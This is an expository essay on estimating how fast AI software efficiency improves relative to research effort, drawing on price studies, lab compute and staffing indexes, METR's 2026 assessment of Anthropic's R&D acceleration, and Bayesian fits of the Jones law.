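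Small models have improved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Profit margins don't affect this comparison, because it is based on which models fit on given hardware. However, it does not show how much of the improvement came from new methods and how much from longer training.

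### Removing chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the price trend that comes from software. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but use many more tokens. They then fitted an equation to each benchmark:

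log(price) = a + b · logit(score) + c · t

Here t is time, and the logit is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the change in price at a constant score. The main analysis used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Among these models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 per year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

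To limit the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these, so sellers have little room to charge much above cost. They then removed the hardware trend. For GPQA Diamond, the calculation is:

1. The price of a fixed score on open models fell by a factor of 4.60 a year.
2. The cost of a given amount of hardware performance fell by 30% a year, to 0.70 of its previous level, which is a factor of 1/0.70, or 1.43.
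3. Dividing 4.60 by 1.43 leaves 3.22 times a year for software.

In logarithms, this is 1.53 − 0.36 = 1.17, so running efficiency doubled about every 7 months. The 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. The result on the mathematics problems was almost the same, at 3.28 times a year.

The hardware step is questionable. Gundlach and colleagues took their hardware trend from an Epoch AI article whose title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as around 30% a year. That improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance by only 23%, so the divisor should be 1.3, which makes the software gain 3.54 times a year. This correction shortens the doubling time by about two weeks.

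A larger error could come from measuring chips by their arithmetic speed, because running a model also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Chips therefore became about 1.8 times better at running agents per unit of computing capacity. If the same had been true in 2024 and 2025, with no change in what buyers paid per unit of computing capacity, the full hardware factor would have been about 2.5 and the software gain only 1.8 times a year. The estimate covers a later year and only agents, so it gives reason to suspect that the correction is too small but doesn't show by how much.

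The effect of competition on prices is also uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, prices across all models fell 1.15 times as fast as prices for open models, but on the mathematics problems they fell 2.5 times as fast. The choice of models matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included open models that were not the best value for their date, the hardware-adjusted factor for GPQA Diamond was 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. They point out that developers often aim for speed or other goals, so the best-value models are a better guide to what is technically possible. Even among these models, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 a year in the lowest.

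Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a study of model energy use by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold efficiency gain from 2023 to 2025, excluding hardware improvements. If that gain took two years, it amounts to only about 1.8-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a slower fall in prices using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Statistical agencies usually track the price of the same product over time. By this method, AI prices fell only 0.10 log points (about 10%) a year over 2025 to 2026. The method misses most of the change because sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better or cheaper one. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell 0.73 log points a year, a factor of about 2.1, before any correction for hardware. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training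 data moved this figure by 0.49, even though it hardly changed the ranking of models.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues counted tokens too, but found that the price of reaching a fixed score still fell steeply. They also found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by 3 to 18 times a year. A buyer who always moves to the newest model may therefore save nothing, even though last year's performance becomes much cheaper.

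| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Log growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller, used by Forethought | Price per token at equal performance | 10 times | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| Roodman | Cost of a fixed score, five benchmarks | 13 times | 2.56 | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 5.3 times | 1.67 | 5.0 months |
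| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | The same, with hardware removed | 3.2 times | 1.17 | 7.1 months |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted price per token | 2.1 times | 0.73 | 11.4 months |

The fourth row's figure is the best of these for calculating r because it is the only one intended to measure the effect of software alone. It still includes savings from overtraining and distillation, so it may be too high for a lab whose compute has stopped growing.

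### One figure for both trends

Forethought chose its growth rate before most of this evidence existed. It started from doubling times of about 8 months for training efficiency (from the 2024 study of language models) and about 4 months for running efficiency (rounded from Appenzeller's 3.6). It took the midpoint and concluded that both double about every 6 months, which is a fourfold increase per year, or a log growth rate of 1.39.

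Forethought argued that the training estimate was probably too slow because it excluded post-training, and that the estimate for running models was probably too fast because it included cheaper chips and market forces, although it also missed some post-training gains. Forethought expected the two kinds of efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, so a value between the estimates seemed reasonable for both.

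Forethought averages doubling times of 8 and 4 months to get 6 months, or 2 doublings a year. But r depends on growth rates, and averaging those (1.5 and 3 doublings a year) gives 2.25, or one doubling every 5.3 months. Using 6 months therefore makes r about 11% lower, which is a small difference compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

Whether the two estimates measure the same thing matters more. If running efficiency doubled every 4 months and training efficiency every 8, a single doubling time of 6 months would be wrong for both and would hide a twofold difference in r.

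Newer evidence has roughly reversed the two estimates, making training the faster trend. The Epoch AI essay's best guess for all training is tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The software part of the price trend found by Gundlach and colleagues gives a doubling about every 7 months for running models. A six-month doubling time still falls between the two. The ranges overlap enough that the two rates could be equal.

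Tadepalli combines the evidence differently, treating running efficiency as the target and training studies as indirect evidence about it. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the growth factor of 3.22 a year from *The Price of Progress* (a log growth rate of 1.17). The other half is split equally between the 2024 language-model study (0.99), an image-recognition study (0.92), and the part of past language-model progress that did not depend on scale (0.09). The weighted average is 0.92, so running efficiency would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year and double every 9 months. Forethought's rate of 1.39 is about 50% higher, and would raise r by the same proportion if the growth of research effort were unchanged.

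Tadepalli's average is sensitive to the 0.09 estimate, which comes from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That estimate leaves out the two scale-dependent changes that produced most of the measured gain. Dropping it and dividing its weight between the other two training studies raises the average to 1.06, or a doubling about every 8 months.

### Gains from post-training

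Forethought thought 8 months was too slow mainly because of the evidence on post-training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares techniques by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. For example, the gain is 5 if a model with the technique performs as well as a model trained with five times the compute without it.

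Davidson and colleagues calculated these gains from published results. For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining. Most gains in the survey were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

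These gains often apply only to some tasks. The techniques behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but they gave no gain on many other language tests. The survey covers methods available in 2023, many of which later became standard, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Developers later trained models to reason at length on their own, which Ho and Berg estimated brought a roughly tenfold gain.

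A large gain in training-compute terms can still make a model more expensive to run. The alternative to a technique worth C times the compute is a larger model. Under the Chinchilla rule, that model would have √C times as many parameters and cost about √C times as much to run. A technique therefore improves running efficiency only if it raises running cost by less than √C. Applying this rule to figures from Davidson and colleagues gives:

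| Technique | Worth in training compute | Running cost with the technique | Running cost of a larger model instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 times | unchanged | over 4.5 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 times | unchanged | about 3.2 times |
| Choosing among AlphaCode's programs | about 6 times | under 2 times | about 2.4 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 times | 10 times | over 3 times |
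| Agents that plan and search (LATS) | over 10 times | about 80 times | over 3.2 times |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions | over 26 times | 200 times | over 5.1 times |

The first three techniques take less compute to run than the larger model that would match their performance. The last three seem to take more, although their gains are lower bounds. Chain-of-thought prompting would need a gain of 100 to match the larger model's running compute, and rating 100 solutions would need a gain of 40,000. By the same rule, a tenfold gain from reasoning improves running efficiency only if the model uses less than about 3.2 times as much compute per answer. Such techniques help a lab reach a new level of performance sooner, but the lab may be able to run fewer AI researchers until the techniques need less compute.

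Davidson and colleagues could not tell how much the techniques would achieve together or how their value changes as models grow. Researchers do combine them, but a better-trained model may gain less from clever prompting. Multiplying the individual gains would probably overstate the total, as it did when researchers combined pretraining improvements.

### Whether the gains multiply

If training efficiency and running efficiency each grew 4 times a year, it would be tempting to multiply them and conclude that software improves 16 times a year. This would often count the same invention twice. Take again the method that halves the size of model needed, and so makes training four times and running twice as efficient. The product of the gains is 8, but the lab has two main ways to use the method:

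- It can train a model as good as the old one and run twice as many copies on the same chips.
- It can spend the old training budget on a model of the old size, which now performs as well as one that used to need four times the training compute. The number of copies stays the same, but each is more capable.

The lab can mix these strategies, but it cannot get the full benefit of both on the same chips. The relative value of the two depends on how much research a more capable copy does, which the efficiency figures do not measure. Overtraining creates a similar overlap, because a lab can use a gain in training efficiency to train a small model for longer, and the saving then appears in price data as a gain in running efficiency.

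Some improvements multiply each other's effects. Quantization lets a lab run more copies of a model it has already trained, while a better training algorithm might improve the next model without changing its size. If quantization doubles the number of copies and the better algorithm makes each copy 1.5 times as productive, total research output triples. These numbers can be multiplied because both measure research output. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cannot be included in the calculation until someone estimates how much extra research it makes possible.

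Post-training raises the same problem. Researchers can reasonably add an allowance for post-training to the 2024 estimate of training efficiency, which left it out. Price studies, however, use the benchmark scores of finished models, which already reflect most gains from fine-tuning and training to reason. Adding the full post-training gain to a price-based estimate would therefore count much of it twice. The exceptions are gains the benchmarks miss, such as better scaffolding for long research projects. Any upward adjustment to r for post-training has to start from an estimate that excludes it.

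Tadepalli treats efficiency and capability separately instead of multiplying them. If a model writes better code for the same running cost, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because better work on a task can substitute for more of it. Capability rises only when AI can do kinds of research task that previously needed people. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two sets the long-run pace. Both are needed because cheaper copies still cannot do the tasks that need people, and an AI that can do more kinds of task has the same chips spread over more work, with no additional AI researchers.

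## Measuring how fast research inputs grow at the leading labs

The denominator of r is the growth of research effort, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers estimate it from published papers, lab staff, research pay and experiment compute.

### What to count

Earlier studies of AI software counted papers, and Ho and Whitfill did the same in one of their two estimates for language models. They selected papers from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work, using its labels for natural language processing and deep learning. A paper count gives more weight to productive researchers, who publish more. But it leaves out people who train models without publishing, and leading labs keep much of their best work secret. Subject labels also exclude useful work from neighbouring fields. For example, residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, are common in language models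 but owe a lot to computer vision. Counting authors instead of papers has the same problems, and it treats someone with one side project like a full-time researcher.

Staff counts include people who never publish, but they give a new recruiter the same weight as a chief scientist and leave out computing power. Total research pay corrects the weighting if labs pay people roughly what their work is worth. But when labs bid against one another for the same few people, total pay rises even if they do no more research.

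Experiment compute is hard to isolate because outsiders usually know only a company's total compute spending, which also covers final training runs and serving users. The quantity of compute also grows faster than spending, since a dollar buys more computation each year.

### One index from OpenAI's budget

For their other estimate, Ho and Whitfill combined OpenAI's staff and compute from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's yearly spending on compute grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year, a log rate of about 1.3. Its staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year, a log rate of about 0.85.

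To combine the two rates, Ho and Whitfill needed the compute share, which is the percentage by which research effort rises when experiment compute rises by 1%. They inferred it from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute was 1/1.7, or 59%, of those two items combined.

Inferring research effort from spending assumes competitive markets, in which a lab can buy as much compute and hire as many people as it wants at the going price. Such a lab would move money between the two until the last dollar spent on either added the same amount of effort. With the 2024 budget, 1% more compute costs 0.59% of the total and 1% more staff costs 0.41%. If 1% more of both produces 1% more effort, and an extra dollar adds the same effort whether it goes to compute or staff, compute must contribute 0.59 percentage points of that increase.

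The $700 million is a rough measure of research labour because it includes staff outside research and leaves out employees' equity pay. Ho and Whitfill also made a more careful calculation that counted only research staff, added equity and included a broader range of research spending. This gave a compute share of about 0.75, meaning that compute cost three times as much as staff. Their central value, 0.67, is the average of 0.59 and 0.75.

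Real labs may be far from the competitive case. If chips are scarce, another dollar of compute could be worth several dollars to the lab, and compute's share of spending would understate its importance. If instead top researchers are the scarce input and are paid less than their work is worth, that share would overstate compute's importance.

With K for compute, L for staff and s for the compute share, the index of research effort is:

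E = K^s · L^(1−s)

Its log growth rate is a weighted average:

g_E = s · g_K + (1 − s) · g_L = 0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85 = 1.15

Research effort at OpenAI therefore grew about 3.2 times a year, doubling every 7 months or so. The choice of compute share barely affects this result. A share of 0.59 gives 1.12, a share of 0.75 gives 1.19, and no share could take the index outside the range from 0.85 to 1.3. (The share matters much more for predicting what happens when compute stops growing.)

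The formula also assumes a constant compute share, which is hard to reconcile with the growth rates. If compute spending grows at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, the share stays constant only if average pay rises by 57% a year. With constant pay, OpenAI's share would have risen from 59% in 2024 to 78% in 2026.

A larger problem is that Ho and Whitfill used spending on compute, whereas the index should measure how much compute researchers had. If OpenAI's costs followed Epoch AI's hardware trend, in which performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, the quantity of compute grew at about 1.56 rather than 1.3, and the index would grow at 1.33. Without this correction, research effort appears to grow too slowly, which makes r about 15% too high.

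### Spending and staff in 2026

Compute spending has continued to grow at about the same pace. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You estimated that spending was growing 4x per year at Anthropic and 3x per year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, the 2026 figure is roughly ninety times the 2023 one, a little over three years later. OpenAI started from a higher base. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025, and reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

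Staff numbers are less certain. Epoch AI's data imply that staff grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year at OpenAI and 3 a year at Anthropic. But since the end of 2023, market-research firms have given figures for OpenAI about twice as high as those in media reports. A twofold discrepancy spread over three years changes the log growth rate of staff by 0.23 a year. Staff have a weight of a third in the index, so its log growth rate changes by less than 0.08 a year.

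Applying Ho and Whitfill's share of 0.67 to the newer figures gives one index above their original value and one below it.

| Company | Log growth of compute spending | Log growth of staff | Log growth of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2022 to 2025 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| OpenAI, newer figures | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic, newer figures | 1.39 | 1.10 | 1.29 |

All three rows use total compute spending or total staff, so they accurately measure growth in research inputs only if research keeps a constant share of each. This is doubtful for compute. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of about 10. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly kept pace with its revenue. Anthropic's has grown much more slowly than its revenue, so customers may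 be using a growing share of its compute, although higher prices or more efficient models could also explain the gap.

If research fell from 60% to 40% of Anthropic's compute over two years, research compute would have grown at 1.18 a year instead of 1.39, and the index at 1.15 instead of 1.29. An r based on total spending would be about 11% too low.

Public data are not enough to determine how the split between research compute and other compute has changed. Epoch AI separates the two at three companies, Anthropic and the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai. At Z.ai, research compute made up 58% of all spending in the first half of 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staff costs from other expenses, so we cannot repeat the OpenAI calculation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate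 compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. One snapshot helps estimate the level of research compute, but estimating its growth rate requires at least two, because growth depends on how the allocation changes.

### Outside ideas, researcher quality and other staff

An index of one company's research inputs leaves out the outside researchers whose ideas it uses. OpenAI has drawn on academic research throughout, and Ho and Whitfill expect that researchers and compute have both grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. Companies own a rising share of the world's large computing clusters, and universities produce a falling share of notable models. Including academic work would therefore slow the growth of measured effort and raise r. For example, if a third of the effort behind OpenAI's software came from universities and grew at 0.3 a year, total effort would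 grow at about 0.87 a year, and an r calculated from OpenAI's own growth rate of 1.15 would be about a quarter too low.

The correction could be smaller than that. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that academic ideas may be much less useful to a frontier lab, because nobody knows whether they work at large scale until someone with enough compute tries them. Also, not all outside effort has grown slowly. If the labs' spending on data suppliers has grown faster than their own research, including the suppliers' work would lower r.

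Efficiency trends come from many developers' models, so the denominator of r should ideally cover the whole industry's research effort. Including other labs could raise or lower the estimate of r, depending on whether their effort grows slower or faster than OpenAI's. Whitfill and Wu assembled figures for four labs in 2025, but a complete industry index would need much better data on compute. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. That uncertainty is about as large as a full year's growth in OpenAI's compute.

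Changes in researcher quality could also bias the estimate of r in either direction. If a lab hires the strongest candidates first, average quality will fall as it expands, so its headcount will grow faster than its real labour input and the estimate will be too low. But a famous lab with more money may attract better people than it could as a start-up, which would make the estimate too high. The effect is probably modest either way. If average quality fell by 10% a year, labour growth would drop by about 0.11 and index growth by less than 0.04, or about 3%.

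The direction of the error from counting staff who do no research is easier to determine. These staff do not affect the growth rate if they remain a constant fraction of the company. But a lab that starts selling products needs sales, support and legal teams, which may well grow faster than its research teams. Total headcount then overstates the growth of research labour, and the estimate of r is too low. If researchers went from 60% to 40% of OpenAI's staff over three years, their numbers grew at about 0.71 a year rather than 0.85, and the index should be about 1.11 instead of 1.15.

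Non-research salaries also affect the compute share. They help explain why the simple calculation gave 0.59 and the more careful one 0.75.

### Labour that no headcount records

AI tools cause the opposite error. If coding agents let each researcher do the work of two, the lab's labour doubles without a matching rise in headcount. Headcount then understates the growth in research effort, so the estimate of r is too high.

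Before 2025 this made little difference. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked technical staff by what factor AI tools had increased the value of their work. In retrospect, respondents put the factor at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Spread over roughly the two years after ChatGPT's release, the increase to 1.3 adds about 0.04 a year to the OpenAI index. The reported rise from 1.3 to 2 between March 2025 and March 2026 adds about 0.14, enough to make an uncorrected r about 12% too high.

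People may misjudge their own productivity, and METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. The same respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed, but METR expects the gain in value to be smaller. Todd's article describes a dispute from spring 2026 in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, while the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a gain of about 1.6-fold.

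Code output is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In all of them, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total effective output. The gain is well below eightfold because researchers do much besides coding. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

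The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model.

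METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9.

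The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but it is very unsure and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI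 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The twofold estimate therefore depends partly on METR's judgement, and the 80% figure depends almost entirely on it.

### Turning faster progress into extra effort

METR measured an output of research, how fast models improved. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from that result to find how much labour AI added. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

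1. Capabilities depend on software and training compute. If the growth of training compute has not changed, software must have sped up by more than the total. For example, if software used to supply half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double; if it supplied two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty in the speedup and in AI's part of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
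2. Software progress depends on labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, effort rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the lab needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But the second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Ho and Whitfill's index gives labour a weight of a third, so the required increase is between 2 cubed and 3 cubed, or 8 to 27 times. A model by Greenblatt gives it a weight of 0.55, which lowers the required increase to about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

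All these calculations attribute the whole increase in effort to labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if labour and research compute both double, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and compute for 45%. Tadepalli finds that counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This affects how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI, but both inputs belong in the denominator of r.

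Cotra's figure cannot be used to calculate r for the same period. Cotra infers the extra labour from the extra progress by making assumptions about how labour produces progress, which is the relationship r is supposed to measure. An r calculated with the inferred labour in the denominator would largely reproduce those assumptions. Estimating r for 2026 requires a measure of AI labour that does not come from the capability trend, such as surveys or code output. The steady-growth formula is also less reliable when progress is speeding up.

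The independent measures differ widely: Kwa's lower limit is a doubling of researchers' output, while Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold gain. A doubling within a single year would add 0.23 to Anthropic's index of 1.29, which would make r 15% lower than a calculation based on headcount, for the same growth in software. A twelvefold gain in a year would add 0.82 and make r 39% lower. If the gain took longer to build up, the yearly correction would be smaller.

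## Dividing output growth by input growth

Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives an estimate of r. Two published calculations for language models use research inputs at the labs, and a third uses counts of academic papers. Their estimates of how fast software improves are mostly similar, but their estimates of how fast research effort grows differ enough to put some values of r below one and others above it. None of the values here is corrected for a fixed supply of chips, and that correction would lower them all.

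### OpenAI's inputs

Ho and Whitfill divide by the growth of research effort at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, using the index of compute spending and staff described above. With s for the compute share, the formula is:

r = g_A / (s · g_K + (1 − s) · g_L)

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Software efficiency grows 3 times a year, so g_A is ln 3, or about 1.1.
2. Research effort grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15.
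3. Dividing gives r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96.

In doublings, software doubled about 1.6 times a year while effort doubled about 1.7 times.

This estimate of r is so close to one that rounding matters. If efficiency grew 3.2 times a year instead of 3, r would be one. The threefold figure is rounded from the 2024 language-model study by Ho and colleagues. A doubling time of 8 months is a log growth rate of 1.04 per year, which makes r 0.90. Their preferred equation gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, which makes r 0.86. Their 90% interval for the doubling time, around 2 to 22 months, would alone give values of r from 3.6 down to 0.33.

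The efficiency trend covers 2012 to 2023 and the OpenAI figures start at the end of 2022, so the two also overlap by only about a year. Ho and Whitfill therefore assume that software has improved at a constant rate. They think the evidence is consistent with this assumption but weak, and they suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models.

### Papers, and a single growth rate

Ho and Whitfill's other estimate uses their count of language-model papers. They also counted papers in computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For each field, they had yearly paper counts but only one average growth rate for efficiency. They combined the counts with the growth rate using a Bayesian method that Erdil and colleagues developed for fields with very little data.

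A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem possible before looking at the data. The researcher then weights each value by how likely it makes the observed data. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. The method works even with fewer observations than unknowns, but the answer then depends heavily on the prior.

Erdil and colleagues first add random noise to the Jones law:

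dA/A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ · dt + σ · A^(−β/2) · E^(λ/2) · dW

The first term on the right is the original law. The second represents luck, with dW a random draw at each instant and σ (sigma) the size of the noise. Because of the noise, each set of values for θ, β, λ and σ gives a probability for any amount of progress instead of predicting one exact amount, so a researcher can calculate how likely the observed growth would have been under those values.

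Each exponent has a half-Cauchy prior, a distribution over positive numbers with a very long upper tail. The prior has a median of 1 and puts 90% of the probability between 0.08 and 12.7. The implied prior for r, the ratio of the exponents, puts 90% of the probability between 0.027 and 37.5. Its median is also 1, so acceleration and slowdown are equally likely under this prior.

A single growth rate cannot determine r on its own, because for any exponents some value of θ reproduces the observed total exactly. The prior on θ provides the additional constraint, and Erdil and colleagues chose it so that steady growth is the typical case. It centres the initial growth rate of efficiency on r times the growth rate of effort.

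Suppose papers grow at a log rate of 0.5 a year and efficiency at 1.1. If λ is 1 and β is 2, then r is 0.5 and the expected initial growth rate of efficiency under the prior is about 0.25. Matching the data would require an initial rate more than four times as high, which is unlikely under the prior. If λ is 2.2 and β is 1, the expected rate is 1.1, which matches the data. The fit is about as good if λ is 1.1 and β is 0.5. The update therefore favours ratios of λ to β near 2.2 but does little to narrow down λ and β individually.

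Erdil and colleagues' results for two areas of AI show this pattern. They counted authors, whereas the later estimate counted papers. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | β | λ | r | Growth rates simply divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1 (0.08 to 12.7) | 1 (0.027 to 37.5) | none |
| Computer vision | 0.99 (0.22 to 4.05) | 1.41 (0.29 to 6.02) | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
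| Reinforcement learning | 1.02 (0.21 to 3.91) | 1.48 (0.27 to 6.65) | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |

For computer vision, the update narrows the interval for r from a 1,400-fold range to a 3-fold range, but each exponent still has a range of about 20-fold. The median for r is almost the same as the result of simple division, but this is weak support for the division because both calculations rely on steady growth. The Bayesian version mainly adds a range. Erdil and colleagues warn that this range understates the true uncertainty, because the result is sensitive to the prior and one observation is not enough to test whether the law fits.

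The exponents are also implausible. If λ is 1.41, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.7, which implies that each researcher becomes more productive as more are added. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above one unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still usable, and there is a good argument that it is. The prior centres both exponents on 1, so data that favour a ratio above one tend to raise the estimate of λ or lower that of β. Halving both exponents, to about 0.7 for λ and 0.49 for β, gives the same ratio with a much more plausible λ, and a single growth rate is not enough to tell the two pairs apart.

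A longer record might not separate the exponents either. US data on research and productivity cover 67 years, but the two series rise together so closely (correlation 0.974) that, by Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, they provide only about as much information for telling the exponents apart as three independent observations would. Such data can still give a good estimate of the ratio.

Dividing the growth rates is less safe when growth has not been steady. The best example is the open-source chess engine Stockfish, for which Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the law to the full record gives an r of 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48.

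The Jones law itself accounts for the gap. Taking logarithms and differentiating, without assuming steady growth, gives:

r = g_A / g_E + a / (β · g_E)

Here a is the yearly proportional change in the growth rate of efficiency. In steady growth, a is zero and the second term disappears. If progress is slowing, a is negative and simple division overstates r. In the extreme case, a field with a constant number of researchers would still make some progress, and dividing that progress by zero growth in effort would give an infinite r. With Stockfish's fitted exponents and average growth rates, the pace of progress would be falling by about 16% a year, which would lower r from 2.4 to roughly 0.8.

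Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on the chess estimate than on estimates from a single growth rate, because the chess data are much better. Chess engines are very different from language models, so the chess estimate of 0.83 is better used as a warning about the method than as a substitute for a language-model estimate.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is above one and higher than their estimates for vision and reinforcement learning. They say the 90% credible interval "exceeds one as well". They also say that dividing all their estimates by three puts them below one, so the central estimate for language models must be below three. The intervals for the three fields overlap a lot, so the ranking means little.

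These bounds also indicate how fast the number of papers grew. With software growing at a log rate of 1.1 per year, simple division gives an r between one and three only if papers grew at a log rate between 0.37 and 1.1. An r of 2, for instance, would mean a rate of 0.55, or about 73% more papers each year.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt made a rough calculation in a forum comment, using growth rates for language-model research as a whole:

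- Software efficiency grew 3 to 4 times a year. Greenblatt had previously used 3 and raised the figure because of DeepSeek's V3 and the first reasoning models.
- Compute grew 4 times a year, counting both higher spending and better chips. This is an estimate for training runs, and Greenblatt assumed that research compute grew in proportion.
- The number of people working on language models roughly tripled each year. Greenblatt thought their average quality was falling and counted this as a doubling of labour.
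- Twice as many researchers get less done than the same researchers working twice as fast. Greenblatt borrowed a penalty for this from a model by Tom Davidson, raising the doubling to the power 0.7. Since 2^0.7 is about 1.6, labour grew 1.6 times a year.

The compute share also came from a guess, informed by some poll questions. Greenblatt supposed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly after adapting. Because 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this implies a compute share of 0.4, below the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill inferred from spending.

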